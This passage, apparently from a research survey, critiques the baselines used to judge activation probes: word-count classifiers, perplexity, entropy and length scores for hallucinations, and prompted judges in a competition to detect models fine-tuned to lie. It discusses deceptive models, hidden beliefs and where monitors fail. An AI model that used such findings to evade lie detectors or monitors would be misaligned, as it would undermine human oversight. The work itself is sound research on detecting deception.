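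The replacement test is good evidence that these probes responded to phrasing, although some replacements were odd. The instructions to GPT-4o, for example, gave "lauder clothes" as a harmless version of "launder money". The rewording test is harder to interpret. Similar probes had classified most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets as harmless, so these probes might do the same with almost any unfamiliar text, whatever its phrasing or content. Rewording the harmful originals too would have shown whether the probes could still catch harmful content in a new form.

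### Was the probe a fair opponent?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments don't support such a broad claim, because their probe was weak. It used only the last token, and McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes consistently did poorly at detecting high-stakes conversations, while designs that combine all the tokens did best. It was also trained on at most 800 prompts, which is few for a model like Llama-3.1-70B, which represents each token with 8,192 numbers. Trying three layers and three types of classifier changed little, but every version used the last token and the same small datasets.

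The training data probably mattered more than the design. No harmless prompt in the data was phrased like a harmful one, so nothing trained the probe to ignore phrasing. Smith and colleagues included such harmless prompts, and their linear probe remained almost perfect on new jailbreaks and datasets. The models that Wang and colleagues studied could recognise harmful requests when asked directly, with 96.5% to 100% accuracy on four of the datasets. This makes a failure of the training procedure more likely than a lack of information in the model, although it doesn't prove that a better probe would have found the same information at the end of the prompt.

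A linear probe can also miss information because it is linear. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that under certain symmetry and simplicity conditions the only suitable probes are polynomials, the simplest of which is linear. A probe that could also multiply pairs of learned combinations of activations beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points on a task about agreement between tokens. So if a linear probe only ties with a word classifier, a slightly richer probe might still beat the classifier, at least when the property depends on how two parts of a text relate.

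Equal scores don't prove that two classifiers use the same cues. Suppose naive Bayes and a probe each misclassify 50 of 1,000 prompts. They would share only two or three errors if their errors were unrelated (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5), but most of them if they relied on the same cues. Counting the shared errors takes little work once both classifiers exist, although ambiguous prompts and wrong labels can also produce shared errors.

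The comparison also omits naive Bayes on the unfamiliar datasets, where the probes collapsed. Better results there would have given developers a reason to prefer naive Bayes, while a similar collapse would have supported the idea of shared cues. The study does establish that a probe's near-perfect accuracy on familiar harmful prompts means very little, because word counts can come close to it and the same probe may fail on the next dataset.

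### Properties that word counts miss

McKenzie and colleagues tested a word classifier where it was most likely to fail, on data from different sources than its training data. They trained their detectors to recognise high-stakes conversations using examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six outside datasets, including medical reports and social media posts. For the word classifier, they tried raw word counts and TF-IDF with different classifiers and kept the best combination, TF-IDF with a support vector machine. It did far worse on the outside datasets than an attention probe.

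This is roughly what one would expect when the vocabulary changes. A word classifier has no weight for a word that was not in its training texts. A language model, however, has learned from a huge amount of text which words people use in similar ways, so a probe can apply what it learned about one word to similar words.

Two details weaken the result slightly. Before training, the researchers removed examples in which single words, such as "minor" or "trivial", gave the label away. The probe had the same training data, but the filter may have removed words that would have helped a word classifier on other data. Even so, word counts gave 88.9% accuracy on the training data. Despite its large lead, the probe could also depend on a single word. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

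Sandoval and Topcu provide a more precise comparison, designed partly as a response to Wang and colleagues. They studied three safety classifiers, models that label each exchange between a user and a chatbot safe or unsafe. A probe on each classifier's activations estimated how likely its verdict was to be wrong under a particular company's policy, as applied by GPT-5-Nano. The system reversed any verdict that was more likely wrong than right. The main measure was the share of unsafe exchanges missed by the classifier that the system then caught.

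Across three classifiers and two datasets, the activation probe caught between 29.1% and 80.6% of the missed exchanges. Logistic regression on TF-IDF features caught between 6.6% and 55.8%, and was at least 21.6 points behind the probe in every case. A probe that used only the classifier's confidence score was 10.1 to 47.9 points behind, so the activations held more information than that score.

Word counts probably did badly here because the safety classifier had already caught the exchanges with obviously harmful wording, leaving mostly those in which the words are a poor guide to harm. So this result doesn't contradict the near tie on harmful prompts, where the obvious cases were still in the data.

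Sandoval and Topcu could have given the text classifier a better chance, however. They chose the probe's regularisation on held-out data but left the text classifier's at a default value. They also measured the caught share at only one threshold. A classifier that rarely gives confident scores will seldom reverse a verdict, even if it ranks the exchanges fairly well, so comparing AUROCs would help. It would be surprising if better tuning closed a gap of more than 20 points in all six cases, but it could well reduce it.

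### When the wording nearly determines the label

Between these extremes is a study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, had users push back after a model had corrected a false claim ("factual") or declined to share an opinion ("opinion"). They trained probes to detect whether the model then gave in, and trained a TF-IDF classifier on the text of the responses as a control. The AUROCs were:

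| Model | Type | TF-IDF | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The high TF-IDF scores make sense given how the researchers made the labels. GPT-5-mini cut each response down to the part that stated the model's position, and GPT-5 then judged from the text whether the model had given in. When a response begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", the activations can add little. With about 100 test conversations in each of five runs, the differences for Gemma are too small to count as evidence of extra information in the activations. The difference of 0.08 for Llama on opinions is more convincing. The researchers drew a similarly modest conclusion. They had balanced conversation length between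 the classes, which removes one easy cue.

The TF-IDF control could have been used to test the paper's main claim further. In Gemma, a probe trained on one type of sycophancy still worked on the other, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91. In Llama, the AUROCs were only 0.70 and 0.61. Baez and colleagues infer that Llama represents the two types separately, but its responses may simply word them differently. Training the TF-IDF classifier on one type and testing it on the other would help distinguish these explanations. If it also transferred well for Gemma and badly for Llama, wording alone could explain the pattern.

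Sometimes a word classifier is the most important baseline for a probe. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared ways of detecting whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes and word n-gram classifiers both separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. In a pilot, four commercial models labelled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI, even though two of them had written the messages. A paper that compared its probe only with a prompted judge would find a large gain on this task, but a word classifier could achieve much of the same gain.

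### Reporting the margin over text

Kazei proposes to score every probe by its margin over the strongest text baseline instead of by its accuracy:

margin = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the strongest text baseline

Kazei fits four baselines for each property, ranging from TF-IDF to classifiers that also use the question's subject area and expected difficulty, and subtracts the best baseline's score from the detector's. Both scores come from the same data split.

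One of the properties was whether a question concerns events after the model's training cutoff. The probe was 98.2% accurate, which is 3.0 points above the best text baseline (95.2%) and 36.0 points above always answering yes (62.2%, or 488 of the 784 questions). Nearly all of the questions about later events mention a year, which a text baseline can use. Kazei treats this result as a check that the dataset works as intended, not as evidence about the model's internals.

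The margin is a clear improvement on raw accuracy, but it shouldn't replace the two scores behind it. When accuracy is near 100%, a small margin can mean a large reduction in errors. In the cutoff example, the probe made about 14 errors and the text baseline about 38, a reduction of more than 60%. For predicting refusals, the margin was 7.4 points, but the reduction was only about 41%. The margins alone would make the probe's advantage look much smaller in the cutoff example.

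Small margins also call for caution because Kazei takes the probe's best result from 29 layers but the best text result from only four baselines. Choosing from more options would make the expected margin slightly positive even if the activations added nothing. A better text classifier could shrink the margin further.

Results for other models show why one margin can't settle whether a property is in the activations. On Qwen3-1.7B, probes that predict whether an answer will be correct had margins of about three points or less on Kazei's own questions, and 4.4 points on balanced samples from PopQA, a public set of factual questions. On PopQA, the margin for Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 points, and 20.8 after Kazei removed the refusals. A larger Qwen model reached only 5.8 points, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suspects it comes from a stage in Llama's later training that teaches the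 model to refuse questions it would get wrong. Whatever the cause, some models' activations evidently hold information about correctness.

Subtracting the text baseline's accuracy from the probe's can also miss information that the activations provide and the baseline lacks. Suppose a text classifier and a probe each classify 85% of the questions correctly, but often different ones. The difference in accuracy is zero, yet a classifier given both inputs might reach 92%. Comparing that classifier with the text-only one would show that the activations add seven points to the accuracy a simple classifier gets from the words alone.

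## Perplexity, entropy and answer length in hallucination detection

Research on hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported, usually compares probes with scores calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. Unlike a word-count classifier, these scores need no labelled texts. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples often beats them easily. Many published rankings also relied on labels that wrongly marked long answers as false.

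### Three scores and what they measure

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Write p_t for the probability of the token it chose at position *t*, and L for the number of tokens in the answer. Then

perplexity = exp[−(1/L) Σ_t ln p_t]

Suppose a model answers the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" with "George Eliot", in three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, the cube root of that is 0.71, and the perplexity is 1/0.71, or 1.41. A model that was certain of every token would have a perplexity of 1.

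Length-normalised entropy extends the calculation to K answers that the researcher samples at random from the model:

length-normalised entropy = −(1/K) Σ_k (1/L_k) ln p(answer k)

A model might produce "George Eliot" twice, and "It was George Eliot", "The author was George Eliot" and "Jane Austen" once each. If the values of −(1/L_k) ln p(answer k) are, in that order, 0.34, 0.34, 0.30, 0.26 and 1.21, the score is their average, 0.49.

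Both scores mix doubt about the author with doubt about the wording. Semantic entropy tries to remove the doubt about wording by grouping the sampled answers by meaning. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a separate language model decides. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, p_m is the share of answers in group *m* and

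semantic entropy = −Σ_m p_m ln p_m

Four of the five answers name Eliot and one names Austen, so the score is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. Treating each distinct wording as a separate answer would give 1.33. Other versions of the score weight each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally.

Perplexity takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. The two entropies require sampling several more answers, usually five or ten, and semantic entropy also requires comparing those answers with each other. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) measured over 12 seconds for semantic entropy with ten samples and 0.9 seconds for a small fine-tuned judge.

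None of these scores compares the answer with the facts. If a model gives the same false answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) reports that every tested detector based only on the model's confidence missed most high-confidence errors.

Readers also have to check what a baseline's name refers to. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), length-normalised entropy is an average over the tokens of a single answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, computes it from sampled answers, but its formula doesn't divide by length. When the samples' probabilities are missing, its code uses the tokens of the main answer instead, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. For Qwen3-8B, the entropy and perplexity baselines have identical AUROCs on 13 of the 17 datasets,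 probably because the code used this fallback.

### Untrained scores against trained probes

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels by checking each item with web searches. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when training also adjusted the model's weights slightly. Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, reached 0.71.

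The probe had two advantages, access to activations and a large set of labels, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Probes trained on one model also detected hallucinations in text that other models had written, which suggests that the labels mattered a great deal. In that case the probe has no access to the internals of the model that made the error, so it works as a trained text classifier. A fine-tuned classifier with the same labels would therefore have been a more informative baseline than semantic entropy.

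Li and colleagues' results point the same way. They include EigenScore, a white-box method that measures how widely the activations of several sampled answers spread, without training on labels. They also include SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on activations with labels. These are the average AUROCs on eight question-answering datasets:

| Detector | Trained on labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
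|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.620 | 0.645 | 0.594 | 0.598 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Detectors that used activations scored lower than perplexity on all four models without labels, but 5 to 14 points higher with them. Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly for the compute it takes, perhaps because it was calculated from only five samples. Whenever all five agree, the score is zero, so semantic entropy cannot rank those answers.

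Some papers, such as *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), compare trained probes with nothing stronger than token entropy and perplexity, neither of which uses the labels that the probes learn from. Such a comparison supports the claim that labelled data help, which few people would dispute.

### When word overlap decides what is false

Even among untrained methods, the ranking can depend on who or what judges which answers are false. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) tested this on 3,610 factual questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each generated one main answer per question, plus ten random samples for the detectors that need them.

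Many earlier papers had labelled answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. It combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that match the reference in order, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with an F1 below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. If the reference is a single word and a correct answer of *n* words contains it once, precision is 1/*n*, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/(*n* + 1), which is below 0.3 for every answer of six words or more. In one of Janiak and colleagues' examples, a full sentence correctly says that Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* came out in 1813, but it fails because the reference is just "1813". The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes with an F1 of 0.5 when the right answer is "24 episodes".

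The researchers compared these labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, which judged each answer against the reference and whose refusals to answer they counted as hallucinations. For Mistral on NQ-Open, overlap labels made 7.8% of the answers correct and the judge 39.0%. (How to build a good judge is the subject of the next section.)

To find out which labels to trust, Janiak and colleagues had three people rate 200 of Mistral's answers, deliberately chosen from cases where the two methods disagreed. Agreement with the human ratings, corrected for chance, was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for word overlap. Choosing disputed answers exaggerates the difference, since the two methods may agree on most answers. The reported figures also don't fit a sample made up only of disputes. Both methods have a recall of 0.957, but if they disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would catch each hallucination,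 and their recalls would add up to 1. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) provide stronger support for the judge in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They had four people rate each of 450 answers and also found that judges agreed best with the human ratings.

Changing the labels changed the order of the detectors. These are average AUROCs over the three datasets, with no example answers in the prompt:

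| Detector | Llama, overlap labels | Llama, judged labels | Mistral, overlap labels | Mistral, judged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

On Llama, EigenScore beats perplexity by 0.048 under overlap labels but loses by 0.039 under judged labels, which are better. A paper that relied on overlap labels would have reported a gain from using activations instead of a loss. On Mistral, EigenScore beats perplexity by 0.08 to 0.09 under both kinds of label.

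Better labels don't always improve perplexity's results relative to EigenScore's. When the prompt included five example answers, which encourage short replies, perplexity scored higher than EigenScore on Mistral under overlap labels (0.777 to 0.760) but lower under judged labels (0.635 to 0.694). On Llama, perplexity scored higher under both types of label.

Janiak and colleagues report a largest drop of 45.9% in their abstract. This refers to perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the difference of 0.268 by the new score. Dividing by the old one, as readers would expect, gives about 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.5 is already chance. Perplexity's margin over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent ability to detect hallucinations.

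### Why wrong labels can reorder detectors

Random mistakes in the labels would not have this effect. Santilli and colleagues worked out what happens when labelling errors are unrelated to a detector's score. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *b* the share labelled false that really are false. Their result simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

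With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.65 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.60. Every detector's AUROC moves closer to chance by the same factor, so the detectors' ranking doesn't change.

The order of detectors can change when label errors and detector scores both depend on something else, such as answer length. Word-overlap labels penalise long answers, and EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. If the judge's labels are roughly right, random errors in the overlap labels would have lowered EigenScore's AUROC, but overlap labels raised it on both models. Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern across four models and four datasets, with length doing well as a detector under word-overlap labels but coming last under a judge's labels. A judge can also share biases with a detector, especially if the detector is itself a judge.

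### Length as a baseline

Under judged labels, length still predicts hallucination better than chance, possibly because longer answers contain more claims that could be false. Suppose an answer is labeled a hallucination if it contains any false claim, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false. An answer with *n* claims then contains an error with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for 5 claims and 79% for 30. In one dataset with very uneven answer lengths, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest.

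Janiak and colleagues tested the length of the main answer, the average length of the ten samples, and the standard deviation of the samples' lengths as scores. With example answers in the prompt and judged labels, the standard deviation reached 0.751 on Llama, compared with 0.746 for EigenScore, and average length reached 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore. Semantic entropy had a higher average than the length scores in every setting, although average length slightly beat it on one dataset, so their claim that length rivals or exceeds semantic entropy is too strong.

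A length score is most useful where answers vary in length. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, predicted hallucinations from answer length alone with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the category of case raised this only to 0.858. On narrow questions with uniformly short answers, the AUROC of length alone was 0.449, slightly worse than guessing.

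Counting tokens takes almost no compute, so a paper on hallucination detection has little reason to omit answer length as a baseline. If a probe barely outperforms length, it may just be a more complicated way to measure length. But a high AUROC for length doesn't prove that a better detector also relies on it. Testing that requires comparing answers of similar length.

### Comparing answers of similar length

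One way to do this is to stratify. The researcher sorts the answers by length, divides them into groups such as quarters, and computes the AUROC within each group, so that a long false answer no longer competes with a short true one. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did this for their "latent critic", a small set of added weights that runs alongside an AI agent and flags invented details in its tool calls, such as a flight date that the user never gave. They compared it with a fine-tuned judge of similar size:

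| Length of the tool call (characters) | Share hallucinated | Critic | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 44.7% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 60.8% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58.4% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 69.7% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

The critic was ahead in every length quarter, so its lead doesn't come from separating long calls from short ones. The longest quarter covers a very wide range of lengths, though, and length could still help within it. In the longest tenth of calls the critic's AUROC fell to 0.865, but that figure is uncertain because there were only 31 calls. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh didn't report an AUROC for length alone, but based on the hallucination rates, a detector using only each call's length quarter would score about 0.59, far too little to explain the critic's results. They did not stratify the linear probe or the entropy scores, so the table doesn't show whether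 those depended on length.

The alternative is to match true and false answers by length, keeping equal numbers of each within every narrow range of word counts and discarding the rest. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, did this for answers that a model had based on retrieved passages. They made the false answers by having a model change one detail, such as a name or number. After matching, length alone had a near-chance AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530 across four models and two datasets, which confirms that the matching worked. Perplexity still had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91.

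Those scores show that perplexity can detect more than length, but they overstate its performance for another reason. A model that has just processed the passage is likely to assign a low probability to an edit that contradicts it. On 875 answers with human labels, perplexity averaged only 0.584.

Matching discards data, so some researchers prefer a statistical correction. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured the correlation between a confidence score and answer length before and after controlling for correctness. For Llama, the correlation on PopQA shrank from −0.16 to −0.02, leaving almost no dependence on length. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, and the paper lists this small remaining dependence as a limitation.

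### Where perplexity points the wrong way

Ansari and Agrahari also tested models with too little evidence. With only one retrieved passage, the AUROC of perplexity fell to 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, though the SQuAD figure is based on only seven supported answers out of 100. Unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones in these tests, partly because the models filled gaps from memory in fluent, familiar wording. With two passages, both AUROCs rose to about 0.75.

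If researchers choose the direction of an untrained score after looking at the labels, an AUROC of 0.200 becomes 0.800 and the baseline is no longer untrained. Something like this may have happened in Janiak and colleagues' tests without example answers. Of the 108 AUROCs for single datasets, a dozen lie between 0.50 and 0.52 and none is below 0.50, although scores near chance should fall below 0.5 about half the time.

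Perplexity was never a strong baseline for some inputs, though it had early success against adversarial prompts. In 2023, researchers showed that an automated search could find strings of tokens that made models comply with harmful requests. The strings looked like gibberish and had very high perplexity, so a threshold could block many of them. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that a threshold alone also flagged too many ordinary prompts, and trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length instead. There is no particular reason to expect such a filter to catch attacks that use fluent sentences, harmful requests in plain English, or lies that a model tells under instructions. In the last case, the instructions can make the lie the most probable continuation.

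Invented tool arguments are a similar case, because agents often fill in a missing date with complete confidence. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's tests on Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.639 on data like the training data and 0.460 on unfamiliar tools. A linear probe scored 0.782 and 0.616. With entropy as the only baseline, the probe would appear to improve AUROC by more than 0.14 in both tests. A fine-tuned judge trained on the same data scored higher than the probe, at 0.915 and 0.884, although its test also included calls to the wrong tool.

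## Building a prompted judge as a baseline

A prompted judge is the usual baseline for a probe meant to detect lies or harmful requests. It needs no labelled examples and takes only minutes to write, so it is easy to build carelessly. A July 2026 competition shows how much care can matter, because one team rebuilt the organisers' judge using the same model.

### How much a better judge was worth

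The competition was about detecting lies by language models. The organisers' announcement, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. A model counts as believing something if it shows that knowledge consistently, including when nothing pressures it to lie.

The suspects were versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super with 27 to 120 billion parameters, many of them fine-tuned to lie in a particular style. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect and use one trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, which was much smaller than any suspect. The white-box track added access to the suspect's internals. Detectors had no internet access and at most 30 minutes for a dataset of 400 conversations.

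EleutherAI, an open research group that led both tracks for most of the month, published its scores alongside those of the organisers' ready-made ("stock") methods. The two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, each covered all three families of suspect. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Uses the suspect's internals | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best stock probe | Yes | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
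| Stock judge | No | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI's judge | No | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's white-box entry | Yes | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

Suppose EleutherAI had compared its white-box entry only with the stock judge. The gain would have been 0.187, and readers would naturally have credited it to internal access. But the white-box entry contained EleutherAI's own judge, so the gain splits into two parts:

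0.945 − 0.758 = (0.945 − 0.926) + (0.926 − 0.758)

0.187 = 0.019 + 0.168

About 90% of the apparent benefit of internal access therefore came from using the stock judge, a weak baseline, as the comparison. Nearly all of this inflation occurred on Notus, where the better judge added 0.329 and internal access added 0.018. On Iris, the better judge added only 0.005 and internal access added 0.021. A researcher who tested only on Iris would have had no reason to suspect that the stock judge was weak.

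The split also depends on the metric. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies cleared, was 0.681 for the stock judge, 0.832 for EleutherAI's judge and 0.890 for the white-box entry. Internal access therefore accounts for 0.058 of the 0.209 gain, or 28%. Because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, some of this gain may come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking.

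The table could mislead in the other direction too. EleutherAI's judge is 0.282 ahead of the best stock probe, but the stock probe had not had a month of work. (EleutherAI trained more than ten probes of its own and had little success with them, although most were of one simple type.)

A higher score than 0.926 was possible without internals. On the last day, a team called SAIN used a fine-tuned model and extensive prompting to reach roughly 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. EleutherAI's white-box entry did not beat SAIN's black-box score.

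### The reworked judge step by step

EleutherAI split the judge's task into smaller ones and controlled what the judge could read at each step:

1. Answer the question. A placeholder hides the suspect's final reply, and the judge answers the user's question from its own knowledge in at most 90 tokens.
2. Extract the claims. The judge reads the question and the suspect's reply, and rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual statements in at most 120 tokens. The prompt tells it to drop persona, emphasis, hedging and filler, and not to assess the claims yet.
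3. Give a verdict. A new prompt casts the judge as an expert auditor of a potentially deceptive model. The judge chooses between "(A) honest" and "(B) deceptive".
4. Swap the options. The judge answers the same question with the two options in reverse order.

In the development data, for example, one suspect replied that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. The first step should produce the fact that Fiji is a country, and the second should extract only the claim that it is not. The judge then only has to check whether the two contradict each other. With the stock method, a small model had to retrieve the fact, interpret the reply and assess its honesty at once.

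The second step probably helps because irrelevant cues affect judges. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate answers from 1 to 10, then added cues that left the content unchanged. A note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ratings by 1.56 points on average. Across the negative cues, every model's average rating fell, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). A list of plain claims has less room for such cues, but EleutherAI's scores are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much any one step contributed.

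The white-box entry added a self-evaluation and a linear probe. For the self-evaluation, EleutherAI gave the suspect model its own conversation as if it were auditing another model, and asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest. EleutherAI took a score from the suspect's probabilities of "yes" and "no" and gave it the same weight as the judge's score. The probe counted only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no checkable claims.

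The larger addition was a second judge with at least three times as many parameters as the first. It counted as white-box only because it used the suspect's exact probabilities. In the black-box track, a team could have asked the suspect the same question and collected its answers as text. The 0.019 therefore combines the effects of a bigger judge, access to probabilities and an occasional probe, and the share due to activations may be close to zero. For Nemotron on Notus, the white-box entry scored lower than the judge alone (0.905 against 0.923).

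Labels such as "white-box" can obscure which model's activations a method uses. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* used the trusted judge's activations, not the suspect model's. Such a method works on any text, including text from a model whose internals nobody can access.

### Choosing the model

In the first week of the competition, a team called yy submitted a black-box detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.90, while EleutherAI's had 0.71. The yy detector beat every white-box entry that week, but the organisers later disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. EleutherAI's permitted judge, a small model, reached only 0.832 after a month of work, still below the score yy got with a stronger model.

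Limiting the judge's size can be reasonable, for example if a developer trusts only a weaker model to watch a stronger one. Researchers who make a performance claim without such a limit should test the best current model they can run as the judge. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that larger models given only a prompt often outperformed lie detectors fine-tuned for the task.

Price and size are not enough to choose a judge by, however. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an expensive judge that praised a bug in the handling of touching time intervals. When the researchers asked that model to solve the task itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts and made variants of the same mistake. A cheaper judge solved the task all three times and was not misled by the error. Three attempts is a very small sample, but the check took only twelve calls per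 judge and cost about 3 pence for the small model and 15 pence for the large one.

Comparing candidates with human labels gives better support for the choice of judge. *Lies We Can See* (2026) did this to choose a judge for deception in a social game. The comparison also allowed a check for favouritism, since the chosen judge and some of the players were Qwen models. Every candidate judge, whichever company had made it, agreed less with people on the games with Qwen players, so the paper concludes that those games were probably just harder to judge.

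### The definition and the context

A probe learns what counts as a positive example from its training labels, but a judge has only its prompt. A one-line question such as "Is this reply deceptive?" doesn't specify the labelling rule, so a judge can give a sensible answer that is scored as an error. For example, Liars' Bench, the source of the competition's definition of lying, includes a reply that correctly places Ankara in Turkey, announces that a deceptive answer will follow, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The label is "lie", but a judge using the everyday definition could reasonably disagree, because the reply isn't an attempt to mislead anyone.

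EleutherAI's prompt fitted the competition's labels more closely. It told the judge to label a reply deceptive if it contained even one confident false claim or "denies knowledge it clearly has". This differs slightly from the official definition, because a false claim can be an honest mistake. The prompt works when the models being judged know the right answers, as they mostly did in this competition, but in ordinary use it would flag many honest mistakes.

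The next choice is how much of the record to give the judge. If an agent writes that all tests passed, only an earlier tool result can show that this is false. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents torn between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, the judge therefore gets the system prompt, incoming messages, tool calls and their results, and everything the agent sent. If it finds a false or misleading message, a second judge looks for signs that the agent knew the message was false or misleading. This judge gets the same record plus the agent's private reasoning, both cut off just after that message so that later excuses don't influence the verdict.

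In *Telling FIBS*, by contrast, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a judge that received one step at a time, without tool results, reasoning or earlier steps. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled steps in the sabotage tests. A single step may be enough to recognise that a command serves a forbidden side task, but a judge with so little context would be a poor baseline for detecting lies about what happened earlier, especially against a probe on activations that reflect the whole episode. The paper reports the exact model version, the settings and the share of requests the judge refused, which makes the choice easy to examine.

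Like a surface-text baseline, a judge should get all the text that the monitored model has processed by the time the probe reads its activations. If that text includes the model's reasoning, the judge's results need careful interpretation. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested detectors on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie, while a judge that could read the reasoning still did well. But the researchers had used the reasoning to verify that the models held those beliefs, so they tested only models whose reasoning revealed them. The judge may not do as well on a model that keeps its beliefs out of its reasoning.

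### From a verdict to a score

The remaining choices are how to word the question and how to turn the answer into a number. When a model judges its own conversations, it can matter whether the prompt presents them as its own or as another model's. The organisers' stock self-evaluation had a mean AUROC of 0.513, close to guessing. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3.5 27B judged its own conversations very well when the prompt presented them as another model's, but this wording did not work for Gemma or Nemotron. A researcher who tries one wording on one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about self-evaluation in general.

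Letting the judge write before it decides usually helps with multi-step questions, but what it writes can also entrench a mistake. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, the judge had to commit to its own solution before assessing someone else's. This helped on the interval task but backfired on a task about durations that neither judge could solve. EleutherAI's first step carries the same risk, because a judge that recalls a wrong fact will flag the correct reply.

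Answer order matters because many models favour one option regardless of content. Suppose a judge gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.70 when it is option B and 0.40 when it is option A. If the judge reports only its more likely answer, it flags the reply in the first order but not in the second. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.55 and removes most of the preference for B.

Using probabilities instead of verdicts has a large effect on the AUROC. If a judge answers only yes or no, many pairs of a lie and an honest reply are tied, and each tie counts as half. The formula then reduces to

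AUROC of a bare verdict = (share of lies flagged + share of honest replies cleared) / 2

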